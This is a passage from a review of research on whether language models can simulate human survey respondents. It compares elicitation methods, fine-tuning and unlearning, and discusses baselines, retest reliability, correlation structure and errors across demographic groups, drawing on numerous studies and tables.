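One way to recover the information that temperature zero discards is to read the token probabilities for the answer options. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the most probable option can still be used as the single prediction. *Survey Response Generation* notes that several tokens can stand for the same option, such as "donald" and "Tru", so researchers have to add their probabilities. Many commercial services return only the few most probable tokens, which can leave an option with no reported probability. A model may also begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't indicate the choice. Answers made up of several tokens are harder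 still to handle. According to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), reading one distribution over 300 airports takes 300 to 900 runs of the model.

The other way is to ask the model to state the percentages, for example "A: 40%, B: 35%, C: 25%", as Hu and colleagues did for SimBench. Liu and colleagues also found that stated percentages came closer to the human answers on the World Values Survey. In their results below, 1 is a perfect score. The accuracy rows compare the model's top answer with each country's most common answer and give partial credit for near misses.

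| | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with human distribution, token probabilities | 0.765 | 0.804 | 0.779 |
| Match with human distribution, stated percentages | 0.875 | 0.865 | 0.843 |
| Accuracy of top answer, token probabilities | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.748 |
| Accuracy of top answer, stated percentages | 0.809 | 0.791 | 0.765 |

Stating percentages improved the match for all three models and had no consistent effect on the accuracy of the top answer. The difference can be large when there are many possible answers. In a test reported in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Llama-3.3-70B named only two destinations for travellers leaving Indianapolis across 300 separate calls, but listed 35 when asked once for a distribution.

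Stated percentages also have problems. On the World Values Survey, they were slightly too spread out, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 for people. A model that spreads its percentages widely will match any population whose opinions are evenly divided, whether or not it has learned anything about that population. When the prompts didn't specify a country to simulate, OLMo's percentages matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to the nearly uniform spread of Mongolian respondents' answers.

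The percentages a model states may also differ from how it answers as a person. Averaged over the three models, the top answer in the stated distribution differed from the top answer in the token probabilities on 37% of questions. Accurate percentages are therefore weak evidence that the same model will be accurate when it answers as individual personas.

Liu and colleagues tried to reconcile the model's stated percentages with its token probabilities by taking a weighted average. Suppose a model states 40% for A and 60% for B, but its token probabilities are 95% and 5%. Giving the token probabilities a weight of 0.2 produces 51% for A and 49% for B, which keeps most of the spread and makes A the top answer again. But if 40% of people had chosen A, the stated percentages would already be exactly right, and averaging would make them less accurate. The researchers set the weights on some questions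 and tested them on others. On average over six models and three surveys, the share of questions on which the top answer agreed with the model's behaviour rose from 72% to 96%, but the fit to human answers became slightly worse, with the total variation distance growing from 0.29 to 0.34.

Sizeable errors remain even when researchers ask a model to state percentages. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30 copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet each state a distribution of answers for a demographic group, then averaged them. When the prompt gave one demographic attribute, the average's distance from the group's real answers ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 across five surveys. Adding personas built from people's film reviews or shopping histories rarely helped. Personas built from answers to other questions in the same survey did better on new questions as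 the number of known answers grew.

Asking for percentages requires no training, so researchers can do it with any new question. But most of the evidence comes from published surveys, whose results a model may have seen during training.

### Fine-tuning on human choices

If training for other goals made models worse at predicting people, training on human choices might help. Centaur, the best-known attempt, is the open model Llama-3.1-70B trained further on Psych-101. This dataset is a smaller predecessor of Psych-201 and contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training adjusts the model only on the words that record people's choices. Like pretraining, it uses a log score, which rewards giving each choice its true probability.

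Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments from Psych-201 that were not in its training data. Its predictions improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, about twice the loss they had found from ordinary post-training. So further training does not have to make a model less human-like, and its effect depends on what the training rewards.

Much smaller models can do the same for experiments they were trained on. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on Psych-101. On new participants in the same experiments, models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. The reproduction had a negative log-likelihood of 0.524, against 0.647 for the best model without fine-tuning. This means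 the typical probability given to a person's actual choice rose from about 52% to 59%.

New experiments were much harder. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned model on the familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning did not necessarily harm the other eleven, because the untuned model they had to beat was one of the largest in the study, and size still helped on new experiments. Still, a good result on new participants is weak evidence about new questions. A company that fine-tunes a small model on last year's customer survey can expect it to do well on the same questions this year, but should test it again before adding different ones.

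Log-likelihood doesn't count correct answers, so these results leave open whether fine-tuning reduces single-answer accuracy. *HouseholdBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting households' economic behaviour and beliefs, gives some evidence that it doesn't have to. Small open models outperformed the leading commercial ones on its numerical tasks when the researchers fine-tuned the small models and averaged 16 predictions for each case. Without fine-tuning, language models didn't beat XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, although Fable 5.1 came close.

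### Making a model forget

In *Can LLMs Mimic Household Surveys?* (2026), Ami Dalloul and a co-author asked whether language models can reproduce households' inflation expectations, and tried to remove the information they thought was causing the models' answers to concentrate. According to a summary of the results in Towards Data Science's *Can LLMs Replace Survey Respondents?* (2026), between 44% and 70% of people in three US surveys gave an answer more than three percentage points away from the most common one. Almost none of the answers sampled from five language models were that far away, although the models' average answers were about right.

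The researchers suspected that the models were recalling official inflation figures and published survey averages. Prompts telling the models not to look up statistics, or to ignore everything after a certain date, made no difference. The researchers therefore retrained a small Llama model to forget the figures, using two methods. Gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting the figures. Negative preference optimisation trains the model to avoid them as undesirable answers.

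| | Exactly the most common answer | More than 3 points away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 0% |
| After gradient ascent | 24% | 43% |
| After negative preference optimisation | 37% | 43% |
| People (New York Fed survey) | | 44% |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation both brought the share of unusual answers close to the human level, so a check of the spread alone would not have distinguished them. To see whether the models also behaved like people, the researchers repeated a published experiment in which people state their inflation expectations, read a piece of economic news, and then state them again. The original model and the model after negative preference optimisation each revised their answers by almost the same amount whatever the news was. Only the gradient-ascent model responded differently to different news. In a subgroup that made up 80% of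 its simulated people, information about monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it did among real people.

This is the closest thing to a test of whether memorised results cause concentration. It supports the idea but doesn't settle it, because the researchers also trained the model on survey material during the retraining to preserve its general abilities. Some of the extra variety may have come from that material rather than from forgetting. The economic news experiment used a new task, but it was still about inflation, so we don't know how well the method works for other subjects.

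Its effect on individual accuracy is also unclear, and one result is discouraging. The gradient-ascent model's answers had a realistic spread, but it gave its highest inflation expectations to college graduates and people with high incomes, the opposite of the human pattern.

### Does a better distribution have to cost accuracy?

Correcting the distribution of answers can make predictions about individuals less accurate, as Dahiya noted about fine-tuning. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on both the distribution and individual predictions, mainly using economic games and a personality questionnaire, and found a similar tension. General-purpose models predicted the average answer more accurately but understated how much people differ. Models trained on behavioural data preserved more of the variety but often did worse at predicting individuals. However, fine-tuning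 models on a diverse set of behavioural data improved both.

Averaging several predictions, as in *HouseholdBench*, creates the opposite problem by narrowing the spread of answers. Suppose differences between personas alone would give the simulated households' answers a standard deviation of 3, and randomness in each draw alone would give 4. The combined standard deviation is 5. Averaging 16 draws for each household cuts the random part from 4 to 1 and the total to about 3.2. The averages are better guesses about individual households, but their spread is more than a third smaller. A researcher who wants to know how many households expect very high inflation should use the separate draws.

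A third approach, called rectification, adjusts the simulation's totals without changing the model. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) studies it alongside prompting and fine-tuning. Suppose a simulation predicts A for everyone in a large sample, but a survey of 100 of the same people finds that only 70 chose A. The researcher can subtract 30 percentage points from the simulated share. This corrects the population estimate, apart from sampling error in the small survey, but leaves every individual prediction unchanged. It also requires human answers to each new question.

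The conflict between predicting individuals and matching the population is greatest when researchers use a single answer per person for both. Researchers who keep the probabilities can avoid this conflict as choice modellers do, by predicting the most probable option for each individual and estimating population totals by adding up the probabilities across people. But this works only if the probabilities are accurate, and ordinary post-training makes them less accurate.

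## How much of the reported accuracy comes from knowing the person?

A simulation can predict a person's answer correctly from information about that person or from how people in general answer the question. Individual accuracy combines the two. If 70% of people choose A, a rule that always predicts A will be right 70% of the time without any information about individuals. To find out how much of a simulation's accuracy comes from information about the person, a researcher has to compare its score with that of such a rule.

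### Rules that know only the question

For answers in categories, that rule is the majority baseline, which gives everyone the most common human answer. For answers on a scale, it is the item-mean baseline, which gives everyone the average human answer. ("Item" is survey researchers' word for a question.)

Such a baseline matters most for scores that give partial credit. Suppose people's answers spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. A guess of 0.5 for everyone misses by 0.25 on average, so its accuracy is 0.75 on the measure that Toubia and colleagues use, even if the guesser hasn't read the question. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of Twin-2K-500 participants with those of their digital twins on questions from 19 new studies. The twins' average accuracy was 0.748, while answers drawn at random from each scale scored 0.629.

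In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) left out majority baselines because computing one requires the human answers that the simulation is supposed to replace. They built personas from the earlier answers of people in a Dutch household panel, predicted the same people's later answers, and compared the results with those of a language model given no information about the person. On the panel's recurring questionnaires, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers without a persona and 53.1% with the best one.

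The objection is valid for deployment. But researchers use the baseline to interpret a score, and anyone who can report accuracy already has the human answers needed to compute the baseline.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without a persona shows only how much the persona changes it. In *PrivacySIM*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 40.4% when the prompt described users' experience with AI and their attitudes to privacy, but this was still well below the majority baseline's 48.8%.

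A researcher can also come close to these baselines with a cheap pilot survey. If 70% of a population chooses A, a pilot survey of 25 people will identify A as the majority answer about 98% of the time. For questions answered on a scale, using the average of 25 people's answers to predict other people's answers gives an expected squared error only 4% larger than using the true average. The digital twins' average answers were less reliable than such a pilot. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people.

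### Predicting the average for everyone

Only six of the 52 papers that Ahn and colleagues examined compared predictions with individuals' answers, and none of the six reported an item-mean baseline. (All 52 support the use of simulations, so they do not represent the whole field.)

Ahn and colleagues therefore calculated the baseline themselves for four public datasets, predicting each participant's answer from the average of other participants' answers. One of the datasets, the Megastudy, is the set of new studies by Peng and colleagues.

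| Data | Model | Simulation's accuracy | Item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| American National Election Studies | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned on other experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The baseline scored higher in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, even though it predicts the same answer for everyone and so shows no disagreement between people. Using the median (the middle answer) instead of the mean might have widened the gap, because the median is the best single guess when the score is based on absolute error.

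A model can capture some differences between individuals and still predict their answers less accurately than the human average does. The baseline uses accurate human averages, which the model has to estimate. GPT-4.1's average answers in the Megastudy were typically off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale, and an error of that size can outweigh any accuracy gained from a persona. To measure only how well the predictions captured individual differences, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer from both the predictions and the real answers, then checked whether the deviations from that average matched.

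### Separating a person's views from noise

Part of how a person differs from the average is stable, and part changes from day to day. Suppose a woman answers two questions on a scale from 0 to 100, then answers them again a month later.

| | Carbon tax, first time | Carbon tax, second time | Trust in strangers, first time | Trust in strangers, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human answer | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
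| Her general tendency | +5 | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Her view on this question | +15 | +15 | −15 | −15 |
| Noise | −4 | +6 | +3 | −7 |
| **Her answer** | **76** | **86** | **33** | **23** |

She answers most questions 5 points higher than other people do. Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency the person signal, and they call her views on particular questions the person-by-item signal. Together, the two make up the stable signal.

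The item-mean baseline predicts 60 and 40, and misses her four answers by an average of 16.5 points. A simulation that also accounts for her general tendency predicts 65 and 45, but its average error is still 16.5 points. If it also accounts for her views on the two questions, it predicts 80 and 30, and its average error falls to 5 points. The remaining error is noise, which no simulation can predict.

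A single survey cannot show how much of each departure is noise. Two surveys of the same people can, because their answers share the stable signal but not the noise. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of departures equals the stable share of the variance, where variance means the average squared departure:

$$\text{retest correlation} = \frac{\text{stable variance}}{\text{stable variance} + \text{noise variance}}.$$

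Twin-2K-500 repeated many of its questions after about four weeks. The two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance was stable and the rest was noise. The stable share is the most that any simulation could explain. The digital twins explained about 9% of that maximum, or 5.28% of the total variance. The corresponding figures were 10.77% for the election survey, 4.44% for the Megastudy and 1.83% for SocSci210.

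Those percentages correspond to only small gains in accuracy. A model that explained 5.28% of the variance would have a root mean square error less than 3% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone, even if it matched the human averages exactly and scaled its predictions perfectly.

Most of what the twins missed was the person-by-item signal, which concerns a person's answers to particular questions. It made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the person signal made up the other 6.4. The twins recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal.

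The small signal the models found was real. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Megastudy predictions among participants 10,000 times, much like the earlier shuffling of ten people's predictions. The shuffled predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance, compared with 4.44% when each prediction was matched to the right person.

The signal was also concentrated in a few questions. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about people's own support for policies, the person-by-item signal that the model recovered accounted for 13.4% of the variance. On 29 other questions it accounted for 0.4%, although people's answers to those were almost as stable. One possible reason is that a persona containing someone's politics helps predict their support for a policy but helps very little in predicting how they will respond to a puzzle or a hypothetical purchase.

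A further test suggests that the personas lack some of the necessary information and that the model fails to use some of what they contain. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical model, to the records used to create the Twin-2K-500 personas. It explained 15.35% of the variance, about three times as much as the language model did. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers which details matter for each question. Yet it captured only a quarter of the stable signal, so much of the rest may not be in the records.

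### Accuracy barely responds to a better persona

Peng and colleagues compared three versions of each digital twin: one with no information about the person, one with 14 demographic facts, and one with the full record of more than 500 answers. The last column below gives the share of individual variance each version explained in Ahn and colleagues' analysis, which used a slightly smaller set of questions.

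| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers | Individual variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be chance, but they doubled the variance explained between individuals. The relationship was still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare its correlation of 0.197 to the one between height and intelligence. Accuracy alone, however, would suggest that the extra answers were useless.

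A small individual signal may not show up in accuracy, which also limits what we can conclude from Pilli and Nallur's test with random text, where accuracy barely changed.

Given the full record, four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explained less of the variance in the Megastudy (between 2.19% and 3.44%) than GPT-4.1 did.

The information that best predicts a person's decisions is not always the most obvious. In PrivacySIM, people's past experience with AI often predicted their decisions better than their stated attitudes to privacy did. Yet experienced users were the hardest to simulate. Given both kinds of information, four commercial models averaged 42.4% accuracy for people with strong privacy concerns and moderate AI experience, but only about 37% for the most experienced users. PrivacySIM suggests this is because models treat familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness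 to share data, when many experienced users are more cautious.

### Restoring variety without restoring individuals

Fine-tuning can make simulated answers vary nearly as much as human ones while making individual predictions worse. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers, then tested it on the new studies. The typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. An evaluator who checked only the spread would have missed that the individual predictions got worse.

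The person-by-item signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of variance. The person signal rose from 1.55 to 2.22 points, which made up for only part of the loss. The typical error in the average answers also grew, from 8.6 to 20.3 points on the 100-point scale. The simulated people disagreed with each other almost as much as real people do, but less of their disagreement matched the disagreement among real people.

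A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini from the Twin-2K-500 project lost even more person-by-item signal, falling from 5.67 to 0.52 points. Both fine-tuning attempts were modest. Peng and colleagues also noticed that their model had become worse at following instructions, which may have caused some of the loss.

In the SocSci210 results, a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 170 experiments explained 7.57% of individual variance in those experiments but only 0.73% in 40 others. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.50% and 1.77%, respectively. This suggests that training on human answers helped the model predict individual answers only in experiments it had already seen.

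### A lookup table for demographics

Many simulations give the model only demographics. A fair comparison for these is a rule that also uses the person's demographic group. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built such a rule, a lookup table, from half of the respondents in two surveys and tested it on the other half. For each combination of characteristics, the table predicts the most common answer among real people who share it. If too few people do, it uses a broader group.

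On ten questions from the General Social Survey, the table was right for 58.9% of people. The best-performing language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for the probability of each answer, matched the table. Llama-3.1-8B scored about 8 to 9 points lower. A logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%, higher than every language model.

On 16 World Values Survey questions covering 63 countries, the table's accuracy was 38.8%, while the four language models scored between 17.0% and 24.9% when asked for a single answer. Asking for probabilities generally helped, but the best result was still 11 points below the table's. The table also beat the models when near misses received partial credit. The models were evidently poor at judging what people in a given country tend to say.

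The simulations also relied too heavily on the demographics they had. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% among simulated ones. Giving every member of a group the group's majority answer can inflate a small difference in this way, as it does with framing effects.

Chen and colleagues tested only demographic prompts, and none of their four models is among the strongest of late 2026. Their results provide little evidence about simulations based on interviews.

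### Two headline figures reconsidered

The original Twin-2K-500 twins were 71.72% accurate, which is 88% of the retest rate. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test and obtained nearly the same ratio, 89.0%. Predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6% of the retest rate, so a score as high as the twins' requires no knowledge of individuals.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the first version of their interview study, reported a similar figure. The simulations matched 68.85% of people's answers to the General Social Survey, and people matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time, a ratio of 85%. The revised version adds a baseline that gives everyone the most common answer. This baseline was right 59.3% of the time, which is 75% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers in that version.

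A ratio to the retest rate starts from zero, but even a rule that knows nothing about the person scores far above zero. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and the retest rate a simulation covers:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{simulation} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest} - \text{baseline}}.$$

| Simulation | Baseline | Simulation's accuracy | Retest | Ratio to retest | Gap closed |
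|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 twins | 75.6 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 89% | −48% |
| Park and colleagues, demographics | 59.3 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 76% | 5% |
| Park and colleagues, interviews | 59.3 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 87% | 50% |
| Park and colleagues, interviews and surveys | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 92% | 67% |

The twins and the interview simulations look equally good when their accuracy is divided by the retest rate. However, the twins were less accurate than a rule that ignores the person, while the interview simulations closed half the gap between such a rule and the retest rate. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but it is clear that only the interview simulations beat the rule.

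The retest rate is not a strict ceiling on accuracy either, because a person's earlier answer is also noisy. Someone who would choose A on 70% of occasions gives the same answer twice 58% of the time, by the same arithmetic used for the faithful sampler. A simulation that always predicts A for this person is right 70% of the time. A simulation could therefore score above 100% of the retest rate even if the test has no errors.

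Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simulation can capture what distinguishes one person from another. Their demographic simulations matched a simulation with no information about the person 75% of the time, but matched the actual person only 61% of the time. Adding interviews and surveys lowered agreement with the no-information simulation to 64% and raised agreement with the person to 73%.

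Much of the improvement probably comes from relevant information in the interviews. They directly answer about one in ten of the survey's questions and give grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Some of the gain therefore comes from facts about people's lives rather than from predicting their opinions or choices. The revised study also used Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model than those Ahn and colleagues tested, but the first version gave interviews to an older model and reached nearly the same accuracy, so the newer model is unlikely to be the main reason for the improvement.

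The same study shows how a high correlation can mislead. On a personality questionnaire, the demographic simulations' predictions correlated at 0.73 with people's scores, yet their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as if they had predicted the sample average for everyone. Park and colleagues calculate the correlation across each person's five traits, so if most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, a model that always predicts this pattern will get a high correlation for nearly everyone. Interviews and surveys brought the error down to 0.47, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30.

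Rich personas did not help the simulations predict choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The simulations' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they had. Using people's own earlier choices as the prediction gave an error of only 0.21. Two fine-tuned models had errors of 0.24 and 0.25, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

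## Can a simulation match the overall distribution and still be wrong?

A short program can match a survey's published response distributions without simulating any person. It draws each imaginary respondent's answer to each question at random, in the published proportions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, call this an aggregate sampler. It is the faithful sampler applied to a whole survey.

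A small total variation distance is therefore weak evidence that a language model represents people. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites Doudkin's point that agreement with published totals does not distinguish a model that simulates respondents from one that estimates the population's percentages directly. The distinction is unimportant for forecasting those totals, but it matters when a researcher uses the simulated people to study how answers relate to each other or how groups differ.

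### Correct totals without the relation between them

Suppose 100 people say whether they favour a carbon tax and whether they favour stricter rules for banks, and 50 favour each.

| | People: favour tax | People: oppose tax | Sampler: favour tax | Sampler: oppose tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour bank rules | 40 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Oppose bank rules | 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

The sampler gets both totals right. But 40 of the 50 real people who favour the tax also favour the bank rules, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.6. The sampler draws each answer separately, so only 25 of its 50 tax supporters favour the bank rules, and the correlation is zero. A party using the sampler to plan a bill with both policies would expect 25% of voters to favour both, when 40% do.

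If a share $a$ of people favour one policy and a share $b$ favour the other, the share who favour both can be anywhere from $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$ to $\min(a, b)$. If both totals are 50%, the range is 0% to 50%. In longer surveys, the totals determine even less about how answers combine, since ten yes-or-no questions have ten totals but 1,024 possible sets of answers.

A simulation can also make the relation too strong. If 50 simulated people favoured both policies and the other 50 favoured neither, the totals would still be right, but the correlation would be 1.

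*Beyond the Mean*, which tests simulations on a survey about COVID-19 misinformation, treats matching such relations as a separate goal, called structural fidelity. Much of social science depends on these relations. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* cites a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues in which the average simulated opinions resembled those in the American National Election Studies. But the regression coefficients, which measure how opinions vary with people's characteristics, often differed markedly from the real ones and sometimes had the opposite sign.

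### The aggregate sampler beside language models

Bang, Kim and Min compared the aggregate sampler with language models on three US surveys. The results below are for twelve questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. The models answered as personas, each with a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The researchers then adjusted the simulated answers so that each question's overall distribution matched the human one. This made the simulations equal in distributional fidelity, so the researchers compared them on other measures.

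The party gap is the difference between the average answers of Democrats and Republicans. The topic correlation is the average strength of the correlations between answers on unrelated topics, such as gun control and abortion. Reliability is the correlation between two independent answers from the same persona. The table gives all three as ratios to the human value, so 1 is a perfect match. The correlation error is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the simulated and human correlations for each pair of questions, so lower is better. The last two rows use richer personas that the researchers designed.

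| | Party gap | Topic correlation | Reliability | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of people | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Aggregate sampler | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 1.74 |
| Qwen3.8, demographic personas | 1.18 | 1.43 | 0.62 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 4, demographic personas | 1.48 | 2.04 | 1.19 | 2.16 |
| Qwen3.8, richer personas | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 1.26 |
| Gemma 4, richer personas | 0.76 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 1.08 |

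The sampler fails on every measure. Its reliability is exactly zero because all its imaginary respondents draw from the same distribution, so nothing stable distinguishes one from another. The small party gap and topic correlation are due to chance. In a sample of about 200, even unrelated answers have an average absolute correlation of roughly 0.05.

Yet the sampler had a smaller correlation error than Gemma's demographic personas in this survey and the other two. Across this survey's 66 pairs of questions, its error was about 0.21 per pair, compared with 0.27 for Gemma and 0.09 for a second sample of people. Gemma's simulated opinions were so much more consistent across questions than real ones that assuming no relation between questions was more accurate. Qwen's personas had a smaller error than the sampler in all three surveys.

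A slightly better sampler draws each answer from the published totals for the respondent's own party. This fixes the party gap and raises the topic correlation to 0.66, because Democrats now tend to give Democratic answers on every topic. The correlation error falls to 1.29. Qwen's and Gemma's demographic personas, adjusted to the same party totals, had errors of 1.23 and 1.39, so random draws from the party totals came close to the language models. But the sampler's reliability was still only 0.19, because it treats all members of a party as interchangeable.

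Before any adjustment, the language models made the opposite error from the sampler. Across the three surveys, their answers on unrelated topics were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The simulated voters mostly followed the party line, even though real voters often disagree with their party on something. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most capable of the three models, had the highest figures.

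Researchers can weaken these correlations by adding randomness, but the score then improves only because the answers become noisier. In a survey with questions on climate, taxes and veterans' care, a higher temperature lowered Qwen's topic correlation from 1.54 to 1.04, almost the human level, but also lowered its reliability from 0.62 to 0.39. When Bang and colleagues simulated two rounds of this survey with various common remedies, Qwen's personas switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people over ten days.

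The richer personas replace this randomness with stable differences. Each one has a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some departures from the party line, such as being noticeably more liberal on bank regulation than others with similar politics. At human levels of reliability, these personas had the lowest correlation error for both open models on all three surveys, though that error was still well above the error between two human samples.

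However, the researchers assigned these traits at random, without using the respondents' own answers. Redrawing the traits gives each respondent different views but barely changes the simulated public. A perfected version of this method could match every total and every correlation and still not identify which Democrats dislike bank regulation. Bang and colleagues say they aim to match populations, not individual respondents, which is reasonable for studying public opinion.

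A simulation can also match the totals under one wording and still get the framing effect wrong. In one of the surveys, some participants read a news item about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before giving their views on government spending. The item shifted people's views on its topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's demographic personas shifted by 0.69, even after the researchers matched the simulation's totals to those of the people who read no news item. The richer personas shifted by 0.47, which is still almost five times the shift in people.

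Reproducing the correlations does not require a language model either. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that draws correlated random numbers to generate answers, preserving both the distribution of each answer and the correlations between them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested one, and according to Bang and colleagues, it matched the best language-model respondents. A copula has to be fitted to real people's records, so it can't answer a new question. Answering new questions is the main thing a language model could add, and matching the results of old surveys doesn't show that it can.

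### Errors that cancel across groups

An accurate total can hide large errors about the groups that make it up. If group $g$ is a share $w_g$ of the population and the simulation's error for that group is $e_g$, then

$$\text{error in the total} = \sum_g w_g\, e_g.$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel. In the next example, the two groups are the same size.

| Share choosing A | Group 1 | Group 2 | Total |
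|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Simulation | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Survey average for every group | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The simulation is off by 20 points for each group, but the errors cancel, so it is exactly right overall. Predicting the survey average for each group would produce the same total with errors half as large.

A simulation can also be badly wrong about a small group without affecting the total much. A 30-point error for a group that makes up 5% of the population moves the total by only 1.5 points. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* uses the term structural consistency for a simulation whose proportions are right at every level, from the whole population down to, say, young rural men on low incomes. If a simulation is accurate for all the smallest groups and the groups have the right sizes, its total will be accurate too, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

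*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, on subjects including health, employment, crime and politics. The models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Their answers were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for disadvantaged groups (people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities) than for other groups.

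This is a poor result, because the survey average is easy to beat. A model that got the total and the direction of each group difference right would do worse than the average only if it exaggerated the differences more than twofold. The models must often have got the total or the direction wrong, or exaggerated the differences by that much. Ratto found that they exaggerated differences on some topics, compressed them on others, and rarely identified which groups differ most. Smith also found exaggerated group differences in tests for Pew.

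Adding demographic detail may redistribute errors without reducing them overall. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) gave two small models personas with up to eight facts about each US respondent to the World Values Survey, then compared the results with the same models' answers without personas. The personas did not clearly improve the results overall. Results for most questions hardly changed, while those for a few questions and some underrepresented groups got much worse. One possible reason is that models react to every demographic detail they receive, including those that make no difference among real people, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found by changing one detail at a time.

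According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, many errors about subgroups cancelled out in the overall results of the company's earlier tests. These errors averaged 10 points and reached 30 points in the smallest subgroups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this finding. Some of the error comes from the human data, since a subgroup of only 25 people has a typical sampling error of about 10 points.

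The evidence is mixed. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how many randomly chosen members of a group a pollster would have to interview to match a simulation's accuracy. It used 246 questions from US polls published in October and November 2026, after the models had finished training. The best model matched the accuracy of 27 interviews, compared with 15 for giving every group the overall result. On an evenly split question, samples of those sizes typically have errors of about 10 and 13 percentage points.

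The model may have beaten the baseline here but not in Ratto's study because the polls also broke results down by party, ideology and 2024 vote. Those groups differ so much that the overall result describes them poorly. Another possible reason is that the models estimated percentages for each group directly, while Ratto used personas.

When the researchers put the poll's real overall result in the prompt, the best model's estimates went from being worth 27 interviews to being worth 163, which corresponds to a typical error of about 4 points. This suggests that much of the model's error about each group was also its error about the whole population. Errors shared by all groups do not cancel in the overall result, so whether group errors cancel needs to be checked in each case.

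Some simulations also get the direction of group differences right. In its preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* found that simulated responses predicted which questions would divide people, and in which direction, for three of four characteristics, but not for ideology. In an earlier pilot, the simulation got the direction of the ideological difference right on only 12 of 32 questions, fewer than expected from guessing.

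### When individual accuracy is the right target

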